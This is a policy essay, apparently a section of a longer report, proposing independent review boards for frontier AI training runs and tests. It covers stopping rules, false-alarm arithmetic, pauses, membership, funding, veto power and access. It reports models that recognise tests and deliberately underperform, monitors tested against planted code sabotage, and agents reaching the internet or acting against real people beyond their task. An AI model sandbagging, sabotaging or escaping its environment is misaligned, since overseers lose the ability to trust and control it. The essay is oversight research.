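| Before the start | An attempt by hired experts to steal a test file | The experts succeed | The run waits until the company fixes its security |
| Every 25 days of pretraining | Loss and ability scores, compared with the forecast | A result falls outside the forecast range | Pause and repeat the tests within three days |
| Every 10 days of reinforcement learning | Tests of hacking and of laboratory work with viruses | The model matches human experts | Pause and repeat; if confirmed, resume only with stronger security |
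| Continuously | Records of what the agents connect to | Any connection outside the permitted environment | Staff stop that environment at once and tell the board |
| Before staff use the model | 100 acts of sabotage planted in samples of AI-written code | Monitoring software misses more than five | The model gets no access to the company's own code |
| Before the model helps with AI research | How much faster researchers work with it | They work more than twice as fast | Wait 60 days while outsiders test it |

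The ten tests scheduled during training could raise false alarms. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance of raising an alarm about a harmless model. If the tests use new questions every time and their errors are unrelated, the chance of at least one false alarm during the run is about 40 percent. Repeating any test that raises an alarm, with new questions, and treating the alarm as real only if the second test also raises one would cut this to about 2.5 percent.

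Requiring a repeat test makes it more likely that a dangerous model will be missed. If each test catches such a model 90 percent of the time, both will catch it only 81 percent of the time. A board might accept that for alarms about loss but act on a single alarm about viruses. Pausing for the repeat takes little time. A harmless model would cause half a false alarm per run on average, so at three days per alarm, the pauses would take up a day and a half out of 160 days.

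Repeated testing can also give false reassurance. Monitoring software that catches 90 percent of sabotage on average should fail the plan's test, but it has about a 6 percent chance of passing by catching at least 95 of 100 cases. If the company could run the test ten times with new samples and report only the best result, the chance would rise to about 45 percent. The board should therefore fix the number of tests and see every result.

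The rule about connections would have applied at OpenAI in May, when some agents reached the internet. Staff could still have ignored the rule, but they would have had to explain to the board why they were continuing.

For the last check in the plan, the board could use measurements the company already takes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators verify such figures.

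### Where the comparison with a trial fails

The most serious weakness in the plan is that a model, unlike a drug, may recognise a test and behave differently. It might refuse to attempt a hacking task, or deliberately do badly at it, and then hack something when it finds no sign of monitoring. The board would then see reassuring scores no matter how often it checked.

Testers have partial remedies. They can give a copy of the model extra training to draw out abilities it is not showing, hide tests among ordinary tasks, or examine records of real work. The plan also treats a score below the forecast range as a reason to pause, since a model that suddenly gets worse at hacking while improving at everything else may be deliberately underperforming. None of these measures would reliably catch a model that was good enough at telling tests from real use.

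A trial also has outcomes that people can count, such as deaths and cancers. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, so a gain of ten points at one end of a scale may mean much more than ten points at the other. A board can partly avoid this problem by setting thresholds for particular tasks. An uplift study might be the most convincing test of biological risk, but it would take too long to repeat every ten days.

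A training run also has no control group. In the hormone trial, the women taking hormones did worse than similar women taking a placebo, but a developer can compare its model only with older models and a forecast. If the forecast is wrong, the board may pause a harmless run or let a dangerous one continue.

A training run is in one respect easier to stop than a drug trial. Patients cannot undo having taken a drug, but developers regularly save copies of a model as it trains, so they can pause, investigate, and resume from a saved copy or go back to an earlier one. The saved copies remain dangerous after the run stops, though, because someone could steal them or a manager could decide to use them. A decision to stop would have to cover who may use those copies and how the company guards them.

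### When only one company waits

Anthropic has already shown that a company can put off a training run. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said the company wanted more confidence that the model would behave as intended and better protection against its theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

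The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run will make very little difference to the pace of AI. Using its model, the group estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days, although it suspects this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). One reason is that Anthropic's other research continues, so its scientists can keep finding better methods to use when the run begins. But the estimate covers only when dangerous abilities arrive, and the delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make the model much harder to steal.

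Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help develop later ones. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project estimates that a 14-day wait, applied throughout a period of very rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and the estimates for the longer wait are based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

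Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the weakness of a voluntary wait to the prisoner's dilemma. Two companies may both prefer that both slow down, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so both carry on. OpenAI did pause after the attack on Hugging Face, for two weeks according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026). But it had just had a serious security failure, and a company without one has less reason to stop. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not occasional decisions to slow down.

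Drug companies compete fiercely too, but a company that stops a dangerous trial does not have to worry that its rival will skip trials, because the FDA would not approve the rival's drug. A review board for training runs would need similar backing. Amodei now wants the government to be able to block training and internal use, as well as releases, when the risk to the public is unacceptable. The government would have to follow a defined procedure that avoids secret and arbitrary decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but expects the decisions to be contentious, because the science of assessing these risks is so poor. He would put more weight on limiting how much computing power companies devote to AI research, which requires less judgement about any particular model.

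A national law would not bind other countries. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the AI Futures Project is right, a 60-to-90-day wait could use up between a third and most of that lead by the time AI can do nearly all white-collar work, assuming China did not also slow down. The short pauses in the plan above would use up far less of it. This is an argument for checking models during training wherever possible and saving long waits for models that cross a threshold.

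Amodei and the AI Futures Project draw opposite conclusions from the race with China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not get powerful AI first. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that Anthropic's strategy of staying ahead so that others copy its safety practices also encourages them to race.

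An agreement between countries would need a way to catch cheating. Fudan University describes a proposal in which leading laboratories in several countries would stop together, provided each could verify that the others had stopped. Inspectors could look for large clusters of chips, which are much easier to find than a new training method. But if companies can train frontier models with fewer than 10^26 operations, inspectors will have to watch many smaller clusters too.

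## What would a review board for AI experiments need in order to work?

A review board for AI experiments would need the power to stop an experiment and enough access to know when to do so. The company running the experiment could not be allowed to choose or dismiss the board's members. The board would also need some authority over companies that fund their own research, because American boards got their power over experiments on people mostly from public funding. Universities and technology companies have tried several kinds of board for computing research, and most lacked at least one of these features.

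### Boards that computing has already tried

The best documented board is Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which some AI researchers had to satisfy before they got their grants. Each applicant writes a short statement about how the project might harm society, particular groups or other countries, and what the team will do about it. At least two professors, one from the project's own field and one from another, read the statement and rate their concern from 1 to 5. Early applicants often named a risk only to argue that it was unlikely, so the panel began requiring them to explain how they would reduce it.

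Bernstein and colleagues report that in its first year the panel asked for changes or answers on all six large proposals and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41. One team wanted to build AI tutors, and the panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers. The team promised to design them for classrooms with a teacher present. Another team was working on sensors that detect stress at work, which employers could use to spy on their staff. The panel settled for a promise to explain the privacy protections in every paper, although an employer could still use the sensors without those protections.

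In a survey of the small projects, 58 percent of the researchers said the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again. But 12 of the 35 project leaders did not answer, and a few researchers had applied partly because of the review. Nobody had recorded the researchers' plans before the review, so the survey cannot show how much the panel changed them.

Microsoft Research has had an ethics review programme since 2013. The programme, which the Stanford panel drew on, considers a study's possible effects on communities as well as individuals. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could tie review to something its researchers need, such as permission to hire. At a frontier AI company, computing power would be the obvious choice. The managers who allocate chips could refuse them to any large experiment the board had not approved.

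By 2022 DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, had an Institutional Review Committee of senior staff that met every two weeks to consider projects, papers and collaborations. The company also consulted more than 30 outside experts before releasing the protein structures that its AlphaFold system had predicted. There seems to be no public record of what the committee refused, so outsiders cannot tell how strict it was.

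Many less famous organisations have boards too. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science, and eight described a board that reviewed algorithms. A board at a financial firm approved low-risk models almost instantly and took up to a month to review complex ones, while approval at one health organisation could take more than a year. Thirteen of the 17 mentioned tension between responsible AI and profit, and none could say what result would count as success for a board.

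Some computing conferences review ethics only after the research is finished. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began asking authors to discuss the wider effects of their research. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers sent 13 papers to ethics advisers, and that the conference rejected four and required changes to seven. Ethics review at this stage could keep a harmful method out of the proceedings, but it came too late to prevent an accident during the experiment.

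### One board or two levels?

A handful of companies do most frontier AI work, so a single central board could review all their riskiest experiments, but a committee inside each company would know more and answer faster. Ten of the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed said review works best when it fits into an organisation's existing structures, and no other condition came up as often.

It makes sense to use both a company committee and a central board, as American biology does. The committee would handle routine tests and pass the few dangerous ones to the board, which would also review large training runs. The rules would have to state which body decides on each kind of experiment, or the committee might repeat the board's work, as many hospitals did when they had to share a single IRB.

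Government testers need a reviewer too. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. Staff had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of its test design. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute had made these changes by 1 October and could resume most of its work. AISI had no product to sell, so a commercial conflict of interest cannot explain the accident.

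### Who would sit on it?

In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders who would meet four times that year and advise it on difficult questions about AI. One member soon withdrew. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google closed the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

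Google had picked the members itself, and their job was so broad that almost any political view could seem relevant. A board that decides whether a test environment is secure has a narrower job, so its members can be chosen for qualifications that match it. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier list membership as one of five main choices in designing an AI ethics board, along with its responsibilities, legal structure, decision-making and resources.

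Experts with no ties to the industry are hard to find. Paul Christiano, whom the OpenAI Foundation appointed to its board, has worked on AI safety and standards in government, which is useful experience for overseeing OpenAI. But he also led a research team at the company from 2017 to 2021.

Independent evaluators also have ties to one another. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. He found, for example, that a METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce, and that the head of another group, Guidelight, had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Many of the groups grew with funding from effective altruism, a charitable movement whose donors often regard AI as a threat to human survival.

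Bak-Coleman thinks people who predict that AI will soon destroy humanity are cranks, so he has reason to distrust these groups. His evidence does not show that any of their findings are wrong. But donors who fear AI may prefer alarming results, and evaluators may soften their findings in order to be invited back. Reviewers with different backgrounds would be less likely to share a bias.

Based on the illustrative figures used earlier, reviewing six companies would take only about ten full-time reviewers, with six working on training runs and four on tests. They could come from universities, government laboratories, and fields such as computer security and biosafety. Former company employees could join after selling their shares and waiting a year or two, although some of their knowledge would be out of date by then.

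Some board members should represent the people an accident would hurt. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, want affected communities to have the same voting power as technical experts. For a hacking test, these members might include people who run hospital computer systems, because they would know better than an AI researcher how a break-in could harm patients.

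### Who would pay?

A board that depends on a company's fees has a reason to please that company, as commercial IRBs do. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatures, called for evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern. It also said that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. These are sensible minimum conditions, but an evaluator could meet them all and still fear that a company would not invite it back after a harsh report.

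Meta tried to solve this problem for its Oversight Board, which rules on disputed Facebook and Instagram posts, by funding it through a trust whose money Meta cannot take back. In *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*, published by Tech Policy Press, board members Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos recommended that AI overseers have irrevocable funding, fixed terms, and protection from removal without good cause. By contrast, the trustees who help govern Anthropic serve one-year terms, their trust's agreement is unpublished, and shareholders can override the trust in ways that few outsiders understand.

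Two other writers have asked how independent this kind of oversight can be. Nossel (2026), in *Tying Tech to the Mast*, drew on her time on Meta's board to assess what effective AI oversight would require. Yoshino and Lemos cite her complaint that Anthropic's "constitution", its published principles for its model Claude, has no means of enforcement. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questioned whether the way Anthropic lets outsiders evaluate its models would produce meaningful oversight. A company that chooses its assessors and can decline to renew their access keeps considerable power over them, even if it never edits their reports.

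A company can also abolish a board it created. In 2016 DeepMind appointed nine unpaid outsiders to scrutinise its health business, and they published annual reports that included criticism. The panel ended after Google took over the business in 2018.

The best evidence on payment comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment in which some factories instead got an auditor at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The randomly assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much the source of the money mattered by itself.

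AI companies could similarly pay a levy into a fund, and the board could assign the reviewers. At $200 an hour, the ten reviewers would cost less than $4 million a year in total, split between six companies. The board could afford to pay considerably more to compete with the companies for staff.

### Advice or veto?

In 2025 an experiment at the University of Zurich showed how little an advisory committee can do. Over several months, researchers had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posed as people such as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers used another model to guess a user's age, sex and politics from earlier posts, and tailored the argument to fit. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and its members had not agreed to take part.

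A faculty ethics committee had reviewed the plan in 2024. It told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The researchers went ahead without following the rules. The university later said the committee's opinion was only a recommendation. Swiss law requires binding approval for research on disease and the human body, but this study was about neither. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team agreed not to publish.

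If the committee's conditions had been binding, the researchers would have needed the moderators' permission, which they probably would not have got. But a veto at the start would not have covered later changes to the study. According to the moderators, the researchers switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee.

The Zurich team did at least consult a committee. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to check papers from two large AI conferences. Among the papers that involved collecting data from people, only about a quarter reported an independent ethics review, though some of the other studies may have had one without mentioning it.

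Five of the eight boards that Hadley and colleagues heard about could decide whether a project went ahead. All five were in health or finance, and the only board at a technology company lacked that power. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* states its author's belief that no outside evaluation had ever forced a company to block, delay or restrict a model.

Sahoo and colleagues want to give review boards a veto. The boards would act on triggers set in advance, such as credible evidence of military use or of surveillance aimed at marginalised groups. Researchers could appeal, and institutions could not punish people who objected. Universities could write the veto into licences for their technology, and funders could make it a condition of grants, so the plan would need no new law.

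Sahoo and colleagues' plan would have to change a lot to suit dangerous AI experiments. It covers the transfer and use of research but deliberately does not regulate the research itself, so it would not have stopped OpenAI's hacking test. They also admit that hostile interests could capture a board with veto power.

Their mathematical argument for the veto is weak too. They imagine responsibility passing along a chain of n people or organisations, each of which coordinates with the next with probability α. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is

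ρ = α^(n−1) / n

With the default values of α = 0.95 and n = 6, this comes to about 13 percent. In a second part of the model, organisations that compete without a veto settle at 15 percent of full restraint. Multiplying the two, even the most thorough ethics review would prevent only about 2 percent of the harm. With a veto, the model sets ρ to 1 and restraint to whatever level the board demands, so a board that demands 90 percent restraint prevents 90 percent of the harm. The veto's success is therefore an assumption of the model, and a real board could overlook the danger.

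Formal power can also fail when nobody outside the company backs it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he returned within five days. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) argues that teams set up inside AI companies to serve the public will be largely ineffective unless they are independent.

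The voting rule also matters. Suppose a board has five members who judge independently. Each has a 60 percent chance of recognising a dangerous experiment and a 10 percent chance of objecting to a safe one.

| Rule | Dangerous experiments stopped | Safe experiments stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one member can stop it | 99 percent | 41 percent |
| Three members must agree to stop it | 68 percent | 1 percent |

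Real members talk to one another and share blind spots, so the first rule would catch fewer dangers than this. As a compromise, any member could order a pause of a few days so the board could get more information, but a refusal would require a majority.

A company whose experiment is refused should be able to appeal to a separate panel, which might have five working days to decide while the experiment stays on hold. A board member or company engineer who thinks an approval was reckless should be able to appeal to the same panel. Because a company has more legal help than an engineer with doubts, the panel would need to keep the procedure simple.

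### What must the board see?

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides the access outside testers need into three kinds, a list that would also serve a review board.

- **The model.** With "black-box" access, testers ask questions and read the answers, sometimes using a version without safeguards. "Grey-box" access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and lets testers train the model further. "White-box" access opens up all of the model's internal workings.
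- **Information.** This covers the training data, the tools and settings the model will have, the company's own test results, and its safeguards. A company might give only yes-or-no assurances about its tests, or hand over the full reports and transcripts.
- **Time.** The European code of practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers often get far less.

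More of one kind of access does not make up for a lack of another. A tester with a week may not have time to read a thousand pages of results, and a full description of the training data may not reveal a hidden fault that white-box tests would find. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access and minimal information for small updates, and the deepest access when a model's abilities increase sharply or a decision to release it depends on the tests. By that reasoning, a board deciding on a dangerous experiment should have staff or evaluators with the deepest access, even if its members never use the model themselves.

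Deep access to a model creates security risks. Someone who sees enough of the model's word probabilities can work out parts of its design, and a leaked report on its safeguards would help anyone trying to get around them. Companies can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving reviewers temporary accounts and recording which files reviewers open.

The taxonomy is about testing models, so it covers less of how a company behaves. A board would also need incident records, alerts and conversations with staff well before release, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment of how companies monitor their agents, what those agents can access and whether the models behave as intended. Assessors would publish detailed reports at least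 quarterly and have a clear way to escalate problems.

AI companies have preferred to control when outsiders test their systems. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, wrote that developers may bring in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". A developer may well know when a test would be most informative, but it could also avoid testing when the results would be embarrassing. The board should therefore set the schedule and be able to visit without notice.

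### Secrecy, audits and staff who report problems

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does not publish its decisions, a practice criticized in a Just Security article, and IRBs rarely publish theirs. A board for AI experiments could publish each decision and its reasons after a short delay, leaving out details that would help an attacker. A second body should check what the board removed, because the board could cite security to hide a mistake. Even careful publication may make companies more guarded about what they write down. One person told Hadley and colleagues that audit papers were useless when a company used legal privilege to keep them secret.

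The board would also have to check tests that companies do not send it for review. Suppose a company labels 380 tests as exempt in a quarter, and ten of them are dangerous. If the board audits 5 percent of the tests at random, it has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. Auditing 25 percent raises the chance to about 95 percent. At two hours per test, the larger audit would take 190 hours, more than half the time the reviews took in the earlier example.

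Somebody should audit the board too. An outside group could send it mock protocols with hidden faults, as the GAO did to commercial IRBs. Before each vote, members could also write down how likely they think an agent is to leave its test environment. After a few hundred decisions, anyone could compare the forecasts with what happened. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for testing them, so the board should revisit its thresholds often.

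A board will not learn everything from records. Peter Buxtun knew about the Tuskegee study because he heard colleagues talking. An AI company's engineers should be able to take a concern straight to the board, with any confidential documents they need, and the law should forbid the company from punishing them for it. The Common Rule does not protect IRBs or researchers from retaliation, although Sahoo and colleagues write that federal regulation already does.

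Contractors and research participants need the same right to report harm. McKee notes that companies may ask people who take part in AI studies to sign confidentiality agreements. These people may be too afraid to report harm even if the agreement allows it. A protected channel will bring in some mistaken or malicious complaints, and each extra person who can share secrets makes a leak more likely. The board could limit both problems by having a few trained staff receive the reports.

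### What could replace public money?

Frontier AI companies mostly fund their own research, so a review board would need some means other than the threat of losing a grant to make them wait for its decision.

A licence would be the most direct way to enforce the board's decisions. If companies needed one to train or run models above a certain level, the government could suspend the licence of any company that ignored the board. An article in Fortune (2026) points out that AI companies choose what counts as passing their own tests, whereas Boeing does not decide alone whether a plane is fit to fly, and drug companies do not have the final say on whether their trials were good enough. Licensing would need a new law, and large companies might welcome a licence that kept smaller rivals out.

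Under another plan, the government would set safety goals and license private organisations to check whether AI companies met them. The companies would choose and pay their checkers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to this conflict of interest and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer could lose its own money if it misjudged the risk, so it might require a board's approval before covering a dangerous test.

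Insurance suits moderate harms better than catastrophes. If a policy pays out at most $10 billion and an accident does $1 trillion of damage, the insurer covers only 1 percent of the loss and has too little reason to prevent it. Insurers also have few past AI accidents to base premiums on. And a company could be liable only if the injured people could prove who had hurt them.

The government could instead refuse to buy AI from companies that ignore the board. This could start sooner than a licensing scheme, but a company that sells mostly to the public could forgo government contracts and still ignore the board. Cloud providers could also require review in their contracts before renting out enough chips for a large training run, but the biggest developers own many of their data centres, and some cloud providers are developers themselves.

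A review board could also get its power over companies from membership of the industry's planned Standards Authority, if membership were compulsory. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the companies and the administration could soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA. Leicht, in *Send Them In*, wants the American government to guarantee outside evaluators access to the companies, both routinely and after an incident. That access would help a board find out what had gone wrong, but to stop the next experiment the board would still need control over a licence or something similar.

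| Known failure of review | Design answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Members share the researchers' outlook, as at Willowbrook | An outside body appoints the members, including people whom an accident could hurt | Members know less about the work, and appointments may become political |
| The company pays the board and can replace it | A levy, fixed terms and reviewers whom the board assigns | The company cannot pick the specialist who knows its systems best |
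| Researchers ignore advice, as in Zurich | Binding decisions, with a quick appeal | A mistaken refusal delays useful work |
| The board knows only what the applicant tells it, as in the Gelsinger trial | Access to models, records and staff | Leaks, and time that company staff spend helping reviewers |
| The danger appears after approval, as at OpenAI | Checks during the work, and stopping rules set in advance | False alarms interrupt harmless experiments |
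| Harmless work gets a full review, as with the hospital checklist | Exemptions, quick review and deadlines | Some dangerous tests will slip through |
| Companies understate the risk to avoid review | Random audits and penalties | More reviewers, and more paperwork for honest companies |
| Members refuse too much because they fear blame | Published reasons, and appeals against refusals | Critics can put pressure on members by name |
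| Staff see a problem and nobody acts, as at Tuskegee | A protected channel straight to the board | Mistaken complaints, and a greater chance of leaks |
| Privately funded work escapes review | A licence, with compulsory insurance for smaller risks | A new law, a burden on small developers, and no hold over companies abroad |
| Nobody knows whether the board prevents harm | Mock protocols and recorded forecasts | Reviewers' time, and results that may embarrass the board |
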